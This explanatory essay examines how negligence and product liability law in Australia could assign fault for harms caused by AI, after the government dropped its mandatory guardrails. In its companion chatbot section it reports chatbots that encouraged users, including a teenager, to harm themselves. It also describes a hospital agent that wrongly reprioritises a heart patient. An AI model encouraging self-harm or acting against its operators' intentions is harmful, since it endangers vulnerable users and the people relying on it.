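Husic left the ministry in May 2025. In October the Department of Industry, Science and Resources replaced a voluntary version of the ten guardrails with simpler guidance on six practices, according to the department's *The 10 guardrails*. In December the government published its National AI Plan and dropped the mandatory guardrails. It would rely on existing laws, with each regulator responsible for AI in its own field.

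The government also abandoned the permanent advisory body it had promised in the 2024 budget to succeed the Expert Group. It committed about A$30 million to an AI Safety Institute, which would test AI systems and advise on their risks. The Senate committee cited the Centre's May 2024 submission, among others, in support of an oversight body with functions such as evaluating models. But the institute is not a regulator, and unlike the central body that Angus and colleagues proposed, it has no power to impose duties.

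The government argued that existing laws already apply to AI and that further rules should not hold back its benefits. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had urged it to pause the guardrails until it had finished reviewing the gaps in existing law. The commission saw rules specific to AI as a last resort.

This argument has some merit. An employer who discriminates against women breaks the same law whether a manager or a program ranks the applicants. The human rights commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, had made a similar point to the Senate committee, though she also wanted new rules where AI created real gaps in the law. The government's position also resembles the Centre's 2023 argument that laws should not depend on a particular technology.

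But the Centre's researchers had made that argument together with a demand for better laws and stronger enforcement. The government had acknowledged in January 2024 that existing laws did not do enough to prevent harm. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked the applications, and discrimination law helps only if the applicant finds out and can prove what happened. The sixth and seventh guardrails would have given that person notice and a way to challenge the result. Reviewing the gaps in the law first could avoid duplicated rules, but people remain unprotected until Parliament fills those gaps, and the May 2024 submission's complaint about the pace of reform was justified.

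Suzor is not listed as an author on any of the Centre's 2025 submissions, so they are not evidence of his view of the change. The change makes the subject of his 2025 article with Fraser more important, because people harmed by AI must now rely more on older laws such as negligence.

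## Who is at fault when an AI system causes harm

Negligence is the most general of the older laws that now apply to AI. It makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Fraser and Suzor (2025) argue in *Locating fault for AI harms* that negligence can deal with AI better than much of the legal scholarship suggests, provided courts look for the right thing.

### What a claimant has to prove

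A negligence claim has four elements:

- **Duty:** the defendant had to take reasonable care to avoid this kind of harm to people like the claimant.
- **Breach:** the defendant did less about a foreseeable risk than a reasonable person would have done.
- **Causation:** the breach caused the harm.
- **Damage:** the harm is of a kind that the law compensates, such as a physical injury.

Courts in most Australian states judge breach by weighing how likely and how serious the harm was against the burden of preventing it and the social value of the activity. This is easy enough when a customer slips on a floor that a café owner has mopped without putting out a sign.

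AI makes fault harder to assign because nobody at the company chose the harmful output, and usually nobody saw it beforehand. Monash Lens' *The rise of the 'machine defendant'* sets out the likely defence, which is that the company could not reasonably have foreseen the harm, or that the AI's unexpected behaviour broke the chain of causation between the company's conduct and the injury.

The long AI value chain is another problem. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) lists developers, users, people who label data, and companies that build one AI system into another. Each can blame someone else, and a claimant may not know who they all are.

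### Looking for hazards instead of errors

Fraser and Suzor's answer comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex, often software-controlled systems. Its engineers treat safety as a property of the whole system, because an accident can happen even when every part works as intended. For example, control room staff who have learned to ignore alarms may ignore a correct one. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dobbe applied this approach to AI. No technical choice about the model can by itself make an AI system safe, so a safety analysis also has to cover where people use the system, whom it affects and the institutions around it.

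A lawyer who looks for an error has to explain why a model produced a particular sentence, which is often impossible. Fraser and Suzor instead treat an AI hazard as a set of social and technical conditions. The main risk factors are what the product allows people to do, the context in which they use it, and how the organisations involved arrange their work. The argument, with its second step taken from a later opinion piece by Fraser alone, runs as follows:

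1. Harm arises from the whole arrangement of people, product and technology.
2. People design and control much of that arrangement.
3. They can foresee its hazards even when they cannot foresee a particular output.
4. A court can therefore ask who should have foreseen the hazard, what reasonable care each of them could have taken, and who failed to take it.

Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the risk. Almost any harm would be foreseeable if the risk is that "someone may become distressed while using a chatbot", but none would be if the risk is that "this model will write this sentence to this user on a particular night". Claimants will therefore prefer a broader description than companies will.

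Australian law already tends to describe risk fairly broadly. In *Chapman v Hearse* (1961), a careless driver caused a crash, and another car killed a doctor who had stopped to help. The High Court held the first driver partly responsible for the doctor's death because harm of that general kind was foreseeable, even though nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of events. Fraser and Suzor's theory therefore requires less of judges than it may seem to. It gives them a way to describe the risk that is more specific than "AI is dangerous" and that they can check against what the company knew.

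Sometimes even the type of output is predictable. For example, lawyers have filed court documents containing cases that a language model invented. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that such fabrication can follow from a model's architecture and the text it receives, which makes it a foreseeable engineering risk. A fairly ordinary idea of error works well in these cases. The lawyer who signs the document is responsible for checking it, whatever tool they used.

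### The companion chatbot

The best worked example, in the opinion piece *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, is companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner. According to Fraser, several users became emotionally dependent on chatbots that encouraged them to harm themselves or others, and the users acted on that encouragement. In more than one case, companies had marketed the chatbots directly to people with mental ill-health and made them available to children. Users could choose cruel or abusive characters and create their own with few restrictions.

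Companies ordinarily owe a duty of care to people whom their products could physically injure. A duty is harder to establish for psychological harm. In New South Wales and several other states, it exists only if the defendant should have foreseen that a person of "normal fortitude" might develop a psychiatric illness. But a court can take account of what the defendant knew about the claimant, so a company that advertises to people with mental illness would struggle to argue that it expected only robust users.

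On the question of breach, Fraser argues that a company could foresee dependency, manipulation and encouragement to self-harm, because computer scientists have known since the 1960s that people attribute personality and feelings to even very simple chat programs. The company could have kept children out, warned users, removed the abusive characters, or stopped the role play when someone appeared to be in danger. A court would have to give some weight to the fact that some adults enjoy dark fiction, but that does not justify selling the same product to a child.

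To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm would probably not have happened if the company had taken care. Fraser has also written about Sewell Seltzer III, a 14-year-old American who took his own life after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. The transcripts that his mother filed in court include conversations about suicide. Such transcripts don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. A warning might have made no difference to a teenager who was already attached. An effective age check would have prevented the conversations, so a claim based on its absence is easier to prove.

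The systems view is less helpful here than it is for foreseeability. If harm comes from several conditions, the company can point to the others, such as an earlier illness or trouble at school. The claimant doesn't have to show that the company's carelessness was the only cause, but does have to show that the harm would not have happened without it.

Death, physical injury and recognised psychiatric illness all count as damage. Loneliness or dependency without such an illness generally does not, even if it lasts for years.

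Seltzer's mother sued for negligence and defective design, among other things. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims against Character.AI and Google proceed, according to LSJ's *AI chatbots and human rights*. The ruling did not establish that either company was at fault. But the claims Fraser highlights are about failure to warn, careless marketing and careless provision of mental health services, all of which are the kind of human decisions the theory treats as central.

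### Dividing responsibility along the value chain

Fraser and Suzor want courts to consider what was foreseeable to each participant in the AI value chain, and which kinds of care each could take. For a companion chatbot that a clinic recommends to patients, a court could reason like this:

| Participant | What it controls | What reasonable care could include |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the underlying model | Training, testing and terms of use | Testing responses to people in crisis and giving customers the results |
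| Company that runs the chatbot | Characters, age limits, marketing and monitoring | Excluding children, removing abusive characters and acting on complaints |
| Clinic | Which patients it refers | Checking that the product is suitable and following up |

The developer knows how the model behaved in tests but may know nothing about a particular patient, while the clinic knows the patient but probably cannot test the model. Each participant therefore has a different job, and the incomplete knowledge that Weatherall and colleagues described in 2023 does not excuse everyone.

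Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2026) reach a similar position in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*. They see AI development and use as a cooperative process in which many parties have some control but none has complete control. Several parties can therefore be responsible for the same harm, whereas other scholars have worried that nobody would be.

Contracts can still shift the cost, so a company that builds an app may have to pay its customers and be unable to recover the money from the model's developer. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* describes this risk and notes that a British hospital could be liable for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool because of its own duty to keep patients safe. That helps an injured patient, who can sue the hospital without first working out which supplier made the mistake, but it may be less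 fair to the hospital.

### Unpredictability as a choice

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) addresses the foreseeability defence in US law as it applies to personal injuries caused by AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. In one example, a hospital's agent wrongly moves a critically ill heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies.

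In some states, including New York, judges examine the facts closely when deciding whether a duty exists. The developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this particular mistake, and the claim could fail before reaching a jury. Abungu wants these judges to treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) as foreseeable when they decide on duty. The developer could still argue to the jury that it had taken reasonable care or that the specific harm was unforeseeable.

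Abungu argues that developers should not be able to use unpredictability as a defence, because they chose to build unpredictable systems. They use large neural networks because these perform better than models that people can understand, and they deliberately let agents act independently. One objection is that the whole industry builds AI this way, but Abungu replies that courts have often found common industry practices careless. Another is that nobody takes precautions against harm they cannot foresee. Abungu answers that wider liability may still encourage general precautions, such as more transparent models, and would give injured people access to a remedy.

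Abungu's argument is weak where it assumes that developers could choose a transparent alternative. A simple decision tree is easy to understand, but it cannot hold an open-ended conversation, so the maker of a companion chatbot has no transparent version to choose. The maker can still decide whether to release the product, to whom and with what limits. Fraser and Suzor base their argument on decisions like these, so it holds even if opacity is unavoidable. Their approach also needs less legal change, because Abungu would relax a rule for one class of cases, while Fraser and Suzor describe the hazard in a way that makes existing legal concepts easier to apply.

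### Getting the evidence and paying for the case

If the hazard is an arrangement, the useful evidence includes marketing plans, test results, complaints and staff emails, which a judge can understand much more easily than a model's parameters. But the company holds this evidence, and a claimant may have to spend a lot on lawyers before a court orders the company to hand it over. The guardrail on record-keeping would at least have made the records more likely to exist.

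US courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to a defendant whose own conduct left the claimant without evidence. Abungu cites *Haft v Lone Palm Hotel*, a 1970 California case about two drownings in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard. A lifeguard might have saved the swimmers and would have been a witness. The hotel is a good comparison for a company that keeps no record of what its chatbot does, but Australian civil liability statutes generally leave the burden of proving causation with the claimant. Mozilla (2025) proposes easing or shifting that burden and improving access to evidence, while keeping fault as the basic test.

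Cost may be the larger obstacle. For *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, Fraser and Stardust (2025) interviewed 20 lawyers, academics and advocates about suing over automated decisions in Australia. Claimants who lose may have to pay the other side's legal costs as well as their own. Most of the interviewees saw a role for litigation, although Fraser and Stardust had recruited them partly through their own networks. One described it as "the last stop" when other kinds of advocacy fail.

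Litigation can work on a large scale. Tribunal decisions, news reports, an ombudsman's report and a Senate committee report did not stop Robodebt, but a class action led the government to agree to repay more than A$751 million and withdraw more than A$1 billion in debts. Because the parties settled, the case produced no binding law for later claimants to use.

Fraser and Stardust recommend better funding for public interest cases, more transparency about automated systems, and networks for lawyers and community groups to share information. They accept that lawsuits deal poorly with collective harm. A chatbot with a double standard like the one Nelson and Suzor found in tweets might do a little harm to many people without giving any of them a negligence claim.

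### Liability without proof of carelessness

Strict liability would avoid the question of fault, because a defendant has to pay even if it took reasonable care. Product liability under the Australian Consumer Law comes close to this. An injured person has to prove that goods had a safety defect and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless (Nguyen 2026, *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*). The economic argument for this approach is that developers can prevent defects better than consumers can, and can spread the cost of injuries through their prices.

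The law has some useful features for AI cases. It has defined software as goods since 2010, and Nguyen concludes that this should cover AI systems. Importers can count as manufacturers when the actual manufacturer has no business presence in Australia. If a claimant asks a supplier who made the product and gets no answer within 30 days, the law treats the supplier as the manufacturer.

The test for a defect is hard to apply to AI. Goods are defective if they are less safe than "persons generally are entitled to expect", and people may have no idea what to expect from a complicated AI system. Most AI defects are also design flaws, which are harder to prove than a fault in a single copy. It is unclear whether cloud and other digital services count as components. Nguyen recommends rewriting the test and learning from the European Union's 2024 directive. The directive covers digital services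 that a product needs to function, and it makes people who substantially modify a product liable as manufacturers.

Some scholars would keep fault as a basis for liability. In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu argues that calling an activity "high-risk" is not enough to justify strict liability, and supports a general fault-based rule that allows a closer look at what each party did. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, gives a qualified defence of negligence for general-purpose models because it is flexible and takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others.

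For the companion chatbot, product liability is probably the better first claim, because the claimant does not have to prove that the company was careless. The systems view is still relevant, because the court must consider how the company marketed the product and how the company could expect people to use it. Negligence matters more when the fault lies with an organisation that uses AI, such as a hospital that ignores repeated warnings about a tool it did not make. A claimant can argue both product liability and negligence, as Seltzer's mother did.

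### Where Australian law stands in 2026

Australia has no special liability law for AI, and its courts have decided few significant cases on automated decisions of any kind. The consumer regulator's successful case against the travel site Trivago, which Fraser and Stardust mention, was about misleading claims for a ranking algorithm rather than negligence. Treasury published a review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law in October 2025. Nguyen cites the review but still thinks significant reforms are necessary.

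The closest thing to official guidance on negligence comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers, which published a statement on unintended harm caused by AI in July 2026. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the statement concluded that English law is generally flexible enough to deal with such cases through familiar doctrines, including negligence and causation. This is encouraging for Fraser and Suzor's approach because Australian and English negligence law have the same origins, but the statement does not bind courts, even in England.

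No Australian court or inquiry appears to have used Fraser and Suzor's theory. The two parliamentary committees that examined AI and social media finished their work in 2024, before the article came out.
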